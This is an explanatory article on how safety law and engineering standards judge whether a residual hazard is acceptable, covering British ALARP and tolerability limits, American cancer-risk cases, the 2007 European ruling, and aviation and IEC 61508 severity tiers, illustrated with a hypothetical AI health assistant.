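# Whether a less severe AI hazard can be judged acceptable: comparative harm and risk thresholds in safety standards

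## What it means to judge a hazard acceptable

In safety law and engineering, an acceptable risk is one that the applicable rules allow a manufacturer, employer or regulator to leave as it is, because no product or activity is entirely free of danger. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used versions of this idea, and AI developers and lawmakers have begun to adopt it.

Judging whether a hazard is acceptable matters most at the end of safety work, when some hazards remain. Suppose a developer has finished testing an AI assistant that answers health questions, and two hazards remain. The assistant occasionally recommends a cream that gives the user a rash for a day, and it sometimes misstates the dose of a heart medicine, which can put a person in hospital. The rash is the milder harm, but does that entitle the developer to leave the hazard that causes it in place?

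### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) wrote for people who draft safety standards. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition in July 2025. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. The guide does not formally define severity, which here has its ordinary meaning of how bad the harm is if it happens.

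Probability (or likelihood) depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. In the cream example, these are how many users ask about their skin, how often the assistant names the wrong product, and whether a user who sees redness stops applying it. A patient who takes the wrong dose may have no such warning sign.

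The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and it tries to correct the common belief that "safe" means protected from every hazard. It also says drafters should avoid using "safe" or "safety" as an adjective where they can, and write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

ISO/IEC treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms for the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, but British regulators distinguish the two. The classic statement of the distinction is in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote for the general public. In this usage, people who accept a risk take it "pretty well as it is", while people who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of certain benefits,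 keep it under review and reduce it further when possible.

The developer of the health assistant can stop working on the rash if it is acceptable in the British sense, but has to keep looking for a fix if it is only tolerable. International usage distinguishes the two less sharply, though ISO/IEC still call for the tolerable level to be reviewed whenever new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable.

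### Why severity cannot settle the matter

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bases its tiers on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. It gives an example using a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. A minor harm with an 85% chance of happening might be acceptable, and so might a serious harm with a 1% chance. Both might become unacceptable if those chances rose to 95% and 5%.

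Caputo and colleagues did not quantify the harms, so this example uses invented values. A rash counts as 1 unit of harm, a hospital stay counts as 50, and the limit on expected harm is 0.9 units.

| Hazard | Chance | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Within the limit of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | 85% | 1 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Wrong dose | 1% | 50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Rash | 95% | 1 | 0.95 | No |
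| Wrong dose | 5% | 50 | 2.50 | No |

In the two middle rows, the wrong dose is fifty times as bad as the rash, but at a 1% chance it stays within the limit, while the rash at a 95% chance exceeds it. A developer who kept the milder hazard only because it was milder would therefore keep the one that exceeds the limit.

The result also depends on how much worse the serious harm is than the minor one. If a hospital stay counted as 200 rashes, a 1% chance of it would come to 2 units and exceed the limit of 0.9. The memo's pattern holds only if the serious harm is more than 18 times and at most 90 times as bad as the minor one, a ratio that no laboratory can measure. More generally, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Fallacies of risk* (2004) that being able to determine how large a risk is does not make someone competent to decide whether people should bear it. For AI, Caputo and colleagues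 call the choice of levels a political question, one that governments have so far mostly left to the companies.

Some harms can't be assessed by multiplying probability by severity. If an assistant gives worse answers to one ethnic group, it may not damage anyone's health or property, so the unequal treatment barely counts as harm under the international definition. Caputo and colleagues also doubt that damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment can be measured on a numerical scale.

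Judging whether a hazard is acceptable requires considering its likelihood as well as its severity, with one exception that works against the developer. HSE allows that an outcome may be so bad that the regulator should refuse the activity outright, however remote the chance. No similar exception allows a hazard to be accepted on the basis of low severity alone.

### Four tests behind one word

Even when the likelihoods and severities are known, "acceptable" is ambiguous. People use it to mean at least four things: that a risk is below a fixed limit, that reducing it is not worth the money or effort, that it is no worse than an existing alternative, or that the benefits outweigh it.

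HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the regulator's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, grounds the fixed limit in equality, on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, the regulator sets a maximum risk, and nobody may be exposed to more than that, whatever the benefits. Although compliance with a limit is easy to check, the limit itself is hard to choose. After a 1987 court ruling on vinyl chloride, a toxic industrial chemical, the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed the health risks Americans face and the standards that various institutions applied to them. It found no level that was acceptable in every case, according to Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* (1994). A single limit also ignores differences between the people exposed. In Fischhoff's example, the same one-in-a-million risk may fall on a middle-aged worker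 who chooses cheap housing by the factory gate and on a child whose parents could not afford to leave when the factory arrived.

Another reason for leaving a hazard alone is the cost of reducing it. The decision-maker compares the harm that a further precaution would prevent with the price of that precaution. British law tilts this comparison towards safety through the ALARP principle, the duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. HSE points out that if cost were the only test, a hazard that was ruinously expensive to fix would pass however many people it hurt.

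Comparing a hazard with what already exists is perhaps the most natural test of whether it is acceptable, and the easiest to misuse. ISO/IEC allow a manufacturer to evaluate a risk by looking at similar products. But Hansson identifies a "sheer size fallacy", the argument that if people accept X, and Y is a smaller risk than X, they should accept Y. Supporters of a technology commit it when they point out that lightning or a falling meteorite is more dangerous, since nobody is choosing between the technology and lightning. A comparison can guide a decision directly only when the things compared are alternatives in that decision, so a regulator should weigh a pesticide against other pesticides, or against ways of farming without one.

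The health assistant's developer could fairly compare its bad skin advice with the advice users would otherwise get from a search engine or a pharmacist. AI developers use a version of this comparison when they count only marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what exists without it. But the risk of a wrong dose is not an alternative to the risk of a rash, because anyone who uses the assistant is exposed to both.

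Under a view closely related to the comparison test, a risk is acceptable once the protective measures are state of the art. Haugen and Rausand write in *Risk Assessment* that this view assumes risks people have already accepted should stay acceptable in future. HSE objects that such a rule would make furniture factories install the clean-room technology that medicine manufacturers use.

Finally, a risk may be acceptable because of the benefits that come with it. Fischhoff considers this the only defensible sense, since people choose courses of action and the risks come with them. A driver will take the extra risk of passing a slow car to save time, but may put off a trip home until well after the bars close if waiting is little trouble. Whose benefits count is still disputed. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across society, and approves an action if the winners could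 compensate the losers, even if they never do. Fischhoff proposes a much stricter rule, under which the benefits must outweigh the risks for every member of society. He concedes that asking everyone is impossible, so the rule would have to rest on general evidence about the trade-offs most people would take. There is even less evidence on AI. Caputo and colleagues think benefits may justify some increases in risk, but say they are still too hard to estimate for a proper comparison.

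Gas heating in Britain shows how much the results of these tests can differ. From 1994 to 1999, the risk that gas would kill a member of the public through fire, explosion or carbon monoxide averaged 1 in 1,510,000 a year. HSE sets the limit for a "broadly acceptable" risk of death at about one in a million a year, so gas passed the fixed-limit test. Yet some landlords were skipping simple safety checks to save money, and HSE responded with enforcement action and publicity for annual checks. The checks were cheap, so the remaining risk failed the cost test. HSE explained that public concern outweighed the low average, which also hid the greater danger to tenants, many of them young. Fischhoff's version of the benefit test would probably have condemned the practice too, because tenants bore the risk without sharing the savings.

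Great Britain had about 57 million people at the time, so even this very low average meant nearly forty deaths a year. Individual risk is the chance that a given person comes to harm in a stated period. Societal risk is the expected number of people harmed, or the chance that many are harmed at once. It can be substantial even when every individual risk is tiny.

### Ranking hazards and permitting them

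A developer can compare the severity of the hazards on its list to decide which to fix first, but none of the four tests depends on that comparison.

In 1993 HSE studied crowd safety at Pinner Fair, an annual event that draws some 50,000 people into a few streets on the outskirts of London. The assessors ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high" to set priorities for improvement. The local authority, the emergency services and the showmen's guild then agreed on measures, and a follow-up study in 1994 found significant improvements. A low ranking was not a reason to ignore a risk, and British law would not have allowed that anyway. Employers must first tackle the risks that most need attention, but they must also reduce even very low risks wherever doing so is reasonably practicable.

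The same separation appears in work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk analysis as informing decisions about whether to accept or mitigate a risk and then, if it needs mitigation, what priority to give it. On this account, a hazard queued for mitigation has not yet been accepted. Rank is also purely relative, so the lowest-ranked hazard on a list may still be intolerable and the highest-ranked may be trivial.

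The relative severity of two hazards is a proper reason for leaving one in place when fixing it would make the other worse. HSE gives the example of a ban on one solvent that pushes factories towards a more dangerous one. Suppose the only way to stop the bad skin advice were to retrain the assistant in a way that made dosing errors more common. The developer would then be choosing between two versions of the product, which are alternatives in Hansson's sense, and leaving the skin advice unfixed could well be right. Some established practice goes further and allows a risk to remain if equal or greater reductions have been made elsewhere, a principle that Ziosi and colleagues cite under the name "globally at least equivalent". Both arguments depend on a real trade-off, so neither applies if the developer can fix both faults at reasonable cost.

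Judging each hazard correctly does not establish whether the system's overall risk is acceptable. The ISO/IEC procedure assesses hazards one at a time, and AI developers mostly do the same in their safety frameworks. Under the invented limit of 0.9 units, ten hazards at 0.85 each would all pass, even though they total 8.5. Traditional risk management has methods for combining risks, from weighted totals to models of how one risk contributes to another. But Ziosi and colleagues find little research on whether these methods work for frontier AI, where the risks include cyberattacks, physical injury, lost trust and discrimination. They also leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

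## When the law lets a small risk stand, 1949 to 2007

In Britain, an employer may leave a risk as it is only when reducing it would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. This is the ALARP principle, and its wording comes from a lawsuit over a death in a coal mine. Britain has no general list of risks that an employer may ignore because they are small.

### The mine owner's computation

A miner died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a British legal-advice charity, the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this had not been "reasonably practicable". The Board pointed to the expense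 of shoring up every roadway. It lost in the Court of Appeal in 1949 because not every roadway needed support, and the Board had not shown that supporting those that did would cost too much.

Lord Justice Asquith said an owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out the precaution only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Asquith expected owners to make this comparison before an accident, not while preparing their defence. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

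The test favours safety in two ways. The employer has to prove that doing nothing is justified, and must take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth.

Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to the casebook chapter *Reasonably practicable*, courts still use the older cases to interpret those words, although the Act's general duties don't give an injured worker a right to sue.

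HSE tells its inspectors to disregard an employer's ability to pay, so a struggling firm owes its workers the same precautions as a rich one. If several options pass the cost test, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least residual risk, even when another is much cheaper. An employer therefore can't defend a new machine guard as safer than the old one if a better guard was available at a cost not grossly disproportionate.

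A large firm can't reject a precaution just because it would be expensive to apply everywhere, either. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) regulates safety on Britain's railways. It expects duty-holders, those legally responsible for a risk, to judge gross disproportion for each activity or piece of equipment, not on the total cost of fixing every similar item they own. The total cost would be misleading because the benefits also multiply with each item fixed.

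Comparing two hazards matters when a precaution creates a danger of its own. Fans are platforms that builders attach to scaffolding to catch falling objects. They protect people in the street, but the scaffolders who put them up may fall. HSE wants the builder to reduce both risks as far as is reasonably practicable. If the risk to the scaffolders is still greater, the builder should leave the fans off.

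### Three regions and their numbers

The Edwards test sets no upper limit on risk. Britain's limits came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should have to tolerate. He thought public opinion should underlie the judgement of which risks are tolerable, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. Many experts disagreed. HSE recalled that some thought the figures were too difficult for most people, and others thought most people would rather believe there was no risk at all.

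HSE published its answer, the tolerability of risk framework, in 1988. It defended the framework at a second inquiry, into a planned reactor at Hinkley Point, and revised it in 1992. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the framework from nuclear power to, in principle, any hazard. The framework has three regions. The figures below are one person's chance of death per year.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What follows |
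|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must stop or become safer, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The duty-holder must reduce the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually press for more, but the duty-holder must still take reasonably practicable steps |

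HSE took these figures from risks that people already ran. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of death was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and demolition workers exceeded it. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home. HSE judged that a risk of that size does not worry people or change their behaviour, as long as they get some benefit from it and proper precautions are in place.

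This reasoning resembles Hansson's "sheer size fallacy", since nobody chooses between living near a chemical plant and having electricity at home. But the comparison only sets the limits, and a duty-holder whose risk falls below the upper limit still has to show that reducing it further would cost too much.

Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted stricter figures. He suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends on whether temporary staff and people who never work with radiation are counted. HSE adopted his figure of 1 in 100,000 for the public, but only as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which could broadly achieve it. The general limit for the public stayed at 1 in 10,000.

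In practice the upper limits rarely matter. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work. HSE explains that it based the limits on the activities hardest to control, and that most British industries do much better. Most dangerous work therefore falls in the middle region, where the outcome depends on cost.

The lowest region gives employers less protection than its name suggests. In 1992 HSE wrote that risks at this level "need not claim attention", but by 2001 it was stressing that the duty to reduce risk applied to them too. The boundary mainly helps inspectors decide where to spend their time. However, HSE would not normally make employers consider trivial risks, or the routine risks of everyday life, unless the work makes them worse.

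How much risk is acceptable also depends on how much it costs to avoid. Rejecting a proposed housing estate costs little compared with making an existing one safer. So HSE advises against most new housing near a hazardous chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public.

Public concern can also bring a small risk under strict control. Four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. Deaths in adventure activities had been rare, but in 1996 the government began to license commercial providers, a form of control it normally reserved for things like explosives and nuclear plants. According to HSE, the public consultation confirmed that people wanted the new controls, probably because they expect a very high standard of care from anyone who takes young people on such trips.

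### Accidents that kill many people at once

Limits on individual risk can miss a rare disaster. Each person living near a plant may have less than a one in a million chance of dying in an explosion there each year, even though a single explosion would kill hundreds of them.

Nuclear engineers used to choose a "maximum credible accident" and design the plant to withstand it, without accounting for anything worse. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority argued that there was no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones. He drew a graph with the size of a release of radioactive iodine on one axis and its expected frequency on the other, and drew a line across it. Only accidents below the line were permissible. The line sloped so that a release ten times as large had to be more than ten times as rare.

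Frequency-number curves, or FN-curves, apply a similar idea to deaths. For each number N, an analyst adds up the yearly frequencies of all accidents that would kill N or more people, and plots the total, F. Suppose a plant is expected to have a fire that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years on average, and an explosion that kills 100 once in 10,000 years. Then F is 0.0011 for 10 or more deaths, because both accidents count, and 0.0001 for 50 or more, because only the explosion does.

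HSE fixed one point on this kind of graph. The risk of an accident that could kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if the accident's estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented plant's frequency of 1 in 10,000 is below this limit. HSE based the criterion on its studies of the danger to people living near a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

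To extend that point into a line, someone has to decide how much rarer a larger accident must be. Keeping F × N constant gives a limit of F = 0.01/N, so an accident that kills 500 or more could happen at most once in 50,000 years. Keeping F × N² constant gives F = 0.5/N², which lowers the limit to once in 500,000 years. The steeper line reflects a stronger aversion to catastrophe. HSE believes that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one person each, and it wants judgements of gross disproportion to take this into account.

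The criterion can rule out a plant that would cause fewer deaths on average than a permitted one. A plant that killed 50 people once in 5,000 years would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year and be at the limit. A firm whose 1,000 workers each ran a 1 in 50,000 risk would cause an average of 0.02 deaths a year, twice as many, but would be well inside the middle region.

Regulators of nuclear reactors also had to consider how risks added up across sites. In 1988 HSE proposed that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had replaced this with a limit for each plant, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and companies would propose new stations one at a time. The combined risk was left to broad judgement. American regulators had meanwhile set safety goals for reactors by comparing their risks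 with those people already faced.

HSE warns that its 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

### Pricing a precaution

Suppose 100 people work in a factory where each has a 5 in 100,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. A new safety system would cut that to 1 in 100,000 and would last 20 years. The number of deaths it would avert is:

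100 people × 4/100,000 a year × 20 years = 0.08 deaths

To compare this with the cost of the system, the employer needs to express it in money. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a value of £1,336,800 for preventing one death, in 2003 prices, so averting 0.08 deaths is worth £106,944. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the employer could refuse to pay more than that.

Under ALARP, the employer multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, the ratio of cost to benefit above which the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. Neither the courts nor HSE has set a formula for this factor. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors start from figures it gave the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, the employer must buy the system at any price up to £320,832. HSE also lets employers discount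 future safety benefits by up to 1.5% a year, which would lower the ceiling to about £275,000.

The new system would leave the workers in the middle region, so the employer has to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk. Cutting it again, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, would avert 0.018 deaths over another 20 years. With the same factor, that justifies spending up to about £72,000, so a £10,000 alarm that achieved it would be compulsory but a £200,000 redesign would not.

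The same calculation applies to mild harms. Suppose the factory's cleaning fluid gives ten of the 100 workers a rash each year, and each of them misses a few days of work. The yearly limits cover only deaths, so they can't be used to decide which region a rash falls in. But a risk this common is neither insignificant nor well controlled, so it belongs in the middle region. HSE values a minor illness of this kind at £530. The 200 cases over 20 years would be worth £106,000, about the same as the 0.08 deaths. If gloves that prevented the rash cost £1,000 a year, or £20,000 over the same period, the employer would have to buy them even with no disproportion factor. The employer could not defend a refusal by arguing that the factory had worse hazards or that nobody dies of a rash.

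The method can give uncomfortable results. In one of HSE's own examples, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283. HSE multiplies this by 10 because the consequences are so severe, but the justified spending is then about £93,000, still less than the value of preventing the invented rash.

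HSE does not let such calculations decide a case by themselves. Employers can't use them to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid following recognised good practice unless their alternative is at least as effective. For everyday hazards, most employers never need to do the calculation. They follow the good practice for their trade, on the assumption that it already strikes the right balance between cost and risk.

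### Objections to the method

Many people object to putting a price on human life, and HSE accepts that no amount of money could compensate someone for losing theirs. It says the figure reflects the small sums people routinely pay to make themselves slightly safer, or accept to run a slightly higher risk. If the average person would pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent one death among them, without knowing in advance whose it would be.

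The other reply is that society still faces the trade-off even if it declines to name a price. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* argues that using evidence-based values more widely would make decisions more consistent, increasing spending on safety in some areas and curbing it in others where the benefits don't justify the costs.

These replies justify having a price but don't establish what it should be. The Department of Transport commissioned a review of the research in 1987 and later proposed £500,000, which HSE places at the bottom of the range suggested by individual studies. The department did not want to move too far from the value it had used before. A single price also ignores differences in how people regard causes of death. *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a study of how people value safety, notes that they fear some causes considerably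 more than others. HSE doubles the value for cancer, though in 2001 it was still planning research to check whether that was right.

Cost-benefit analysis also does not account for who gains and who loses. A company that leaves out a precaution saves money, while its workers or neighbours bear the added risk. Upper limits on individual risk protect people from the worst of this, but much unfairness is still possible below those limits.

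Another complaint is that employers estimate both the risk and the cost of reducing it, even though they have an interest in the result. In 1992 HSE conceded that regulators partly depend on industry for cost estimates, and that these "may well be exaggerated".

According to HSE, the employer makes the first judgement. Inspectors can consult independent specialists and can reject a safety case, the document in which the operator of a hazardous site argues that it is safe enough. When employers calculate the cost of a precaution, they must leave out luxury versions and subtract any savings it brings. If lost production makes up much of the cost, they must show that doing the work during a planned shutdown would not change the result. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost slightly above the limit proves little. The courts make the final decision, and the burden of proof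 is on the employer.

These safeguards work best for familiar hazards, where an inspector can compare a factory with others like it. A new technology has no established good practice, so the calculation matters most in cases where the duty-holder probably knows far more than the regulator.

### American law and the trivial cancer risk

American law has dealt with small risks one statute at a time, and Congress at first allowed no risk of cancer. The Delaney Clause of 1958, named after Representative James Delaney, barred regulators from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of the dose, the likelihood of harm or the cost of a ban. Congress applied the same rule to colour additives in 1960. As laboratory instruments improved, chemists could detect smaller and smaller traces of carcinogens in food, and toxicologists began to calculate risks far too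 small to observe.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), HSE's American counterpart, assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and set workplace limits as low as was feasible for industry. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, and that OSHA had to show a "significant risk" before it could regulate. He thought a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

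The four dissenting justices replied that Congress had put no such threshold in the law, and that workers would bear the risk whenever the science was too uncertain to meet it. OSHA gathered more evidence and reinstated the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

Above the threshold, American law is stricter than ALARP in one respect. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that OSHA must reduce a significant risk from a toxic substance as far as feasible, without weighing costs against benefits. OSHA has since treated a one in a thousand chance of death over a 45-year working life as significant. That is about 1 in 45,000 a year. In Britain, a risk of that size would fall in the middle region, where an employer could still argue that a precaution cost too much.

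Regulators then tried to read a threshold into the Delaney Clause. They relied on the de minimis doctrine, under which courts may let an agency disregard a risk so small that applying a statute to it would be pointless. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19.

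In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that these risks were trivial. It compared them with the risk from eating one peanut with the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a poison from mould, every 250 days. That lifetime cancer risk is one in a million, nine times the risk from the red dye. The court still held that the FDA had broken the law by approving the dyes.

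The judges looked at what Congress had intended. Legislators had kept the clause's rigid wording after hearing complaints that it was too strict. They were alarmed about cancer and saw little value in colour additives, which Delaney had said offered nothing except "eye appeal". Their view of colour additives resembles the benefit test, under which even a trivial risk may not be worth taking for a product that does very little good.

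The number of people exposed matters even at these odds. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans alive in 1987 had faced the estimated risks, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, and the orange dye would have had about a one-in-eighty chance of causing a single case.

In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the federal appeals court in San Francisco took the same view of pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency had let residues of four pesticides that caused cancer in animals remain in processed food because it considered the risk negligible. The court ruled that only Congress could create an exception for negligible risks.

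The strict rule could also make food more dangerous. In 1987, a committee of the US National Research Council pointed out that the clause might keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while farmers went on using an older, more harmful one. "Less severe than the alternative" was a sound argument in this case because farmers would actually have chosen between the two products, but the law did not allow it.

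Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. The new standard is a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure to a pesticide, including residues in food and drinking water and use around the home. For carcinogens with no known safe dose, regulators have generally taken this to mean a lifetime risk of about one in a million. HSE uses the same number for its lowest region but counts it per year, so the American figure is about seventy times stricter over a 70-year life. Regulators must also assess the combined risk of pesticides that harm the body in the same way, so that they can't each pass separately when their total risk is too high.

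The Delaney Clause still applies to food additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because it causes cancer in male rats, even though the agency said the way it does so does not occur in humans.

### The European challenge to "reasonably practicable"

The European Commission argued that British law excused employers too easily. A 1989 European directive required every employer to keep workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work", with no mention of what was reasonably practicable. The Commission raised its complaint with the British government in 1997 and went to court in 2005. The dispute ended with the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007, Case C-127/05).

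The Commission argued that an employer should remain responsible for any harm to workers' health, except in the unusual circumstances listed in the directive, such as unforeseeable events beyond the employer's control. British law let employers avoid liability by proving that the cost of precautions was grossly disproportionate to the risk, although the directive's preamble stated that safety should not be "subordinated to purely economic considerations". The Commission also pointed out that Britain and Ireland had asked for the words "reasonably practicable" during the negotiations and that the other governments had refused.

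The British government replied that the directive required a safe workplace, not one free of all risk, and that each country could decide how to hold employers liable. British employers who breached their duty faced criminal prosecution, which the government considered a better deterrent than damages paid by an insurer. The defence was narrow and took no account of the employer's finances. Britain also had one of the lowest rates of workplace accidents in Europe.

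The court first found that nothing in the directive made employers liable for accidents that were not their fault. The refusal to include the British wording did not change this, because Britain and Ireland had asked for that wording to solve a problem in their own legal systems, where judges would have read an absolute duty literally.

The remaining question was how much an employer has to do to prevent harm, and the Commission had weakened its own case on this point. It had accepted that employers need not eliminate every risk, and that an employer might properly find some risks too small to require preventive measures. But it had not explained clearly what the duty did require, apart from liability after an accident, so the court could not tell whether the British wording fell short of it.

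The court dismissed the case on 14 June 2007 and ordered the Commission to pay the costs. It ruled only that the Commission had failed to prove that weighing cost against safety breached the directive.

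## Severity tiers in engineering standards since the 1960s

Courts usually judge one precaution at a time, often after an accident, but engineers designing an aircraft or a car have to make similar judgements about hundreds of possible faults before anyone uses the product. Safety standards make this manageable by grouping harms of similar gravity into severity tiers and setting the same requirements for every harm in a tier. Depending on the industry, a higher tier may require that the fault be rarer, that engineers do more work to prevent it, or that a more senior official approve the risk. Even the lowest tiers usually require some work from the engineers.

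### Aircraft failures and the one-in-a-billion rule

In the 1960s, British regulators had to decide how reliable Concorde's systems should be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying large aircraft, explains their reasoning. The regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. System faults should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours.

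Checking the combined probability of every hazard against that total proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and gave each an equal share:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and still uses the figure. Its current guidance has five classes of failure.

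| Class | Typical effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Some physical discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
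| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Starting from minor, each more severe class of failure must be a hundred times rarer than the class below it. A failure that kills one passenger may count as hazardous, but one that kills two is catastrophic, so its limit is a hundred times stricter.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the one-in-a-billion figure as an example of a risk threshold, a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. But the FAA does not accept meeting that figure as proof of safety. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, and the FAA can still reject a design that meets the figure if experience suggests that such a failure could happen.

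In a new aircraft, a fault that makes the cabin uncomfortably warm is a minor failure, while one that leaves the pilots unable to raise or lower the nose is catastrophic. For the catastrophic failure, the manufacturer needs a detailed safety analysis covering every combination of failures that could cause it.

The manufacturer doesn't have to calculate the probability of a warm cabin, because the FAA assumes that ordinary industry practice is good enough. But it must examine the design and installation of the heating system, show that a fault there can't disturb other functions, and document the result. If the heating shares complicated electronics with the system that controls cabin pressure, a simple appraisal may not be enough. Even a seat-back screen, whose failure only annoys passengers, must not start a fire or expose anyone to high voltage.

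These checks exist because a failure is minor only if it stays separate from other failures. The FAA warns that several minor or major failures can combine into a hazardous one. A crew can cope with a warm cabin or a faulty display, but may make mistakes handling several such problems during a difficult landing.

### Matching the safeguard to the harm

Factories and chemical plants often rely on automatic protection systems, such as a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, the general international standard for such systems, first appeared between 1998 and 2000, with a second edition in 2010. It uses safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1 to 4, to describe how dependable a protective function must be.

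Engineers set the level by comparing the estimated risk without the protection with the risk they can tolerate. Suppose a reactor without an automatic shut-off would burst and kill an operator once in 10 years on average, and the company's limit for such an accident is once in 20,000 years. The shut-off must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most once in every 2,000 emergencies. That puts it in SIL 3, which covers failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

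If the fault would only scald the operator's hand, and the company's limit is once in 500 years, the shut-off must reduce the risk by a factor of 50, which puts it in SIL 1. The milder hazard still requires a safeguard, but a less dependable one. The level also determines how carefully engineers must design and check the system, because hardware failure rates are of little use in predicting design or software mistakes.

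The standard also includes an example matrix with four classes of risk. A hazard that causes minor injuries more than once every 1,000 years is in the same class as one that kills several people once every 100,000 to one million years. The company may leave either risk in place only if it passes the ALARP test.

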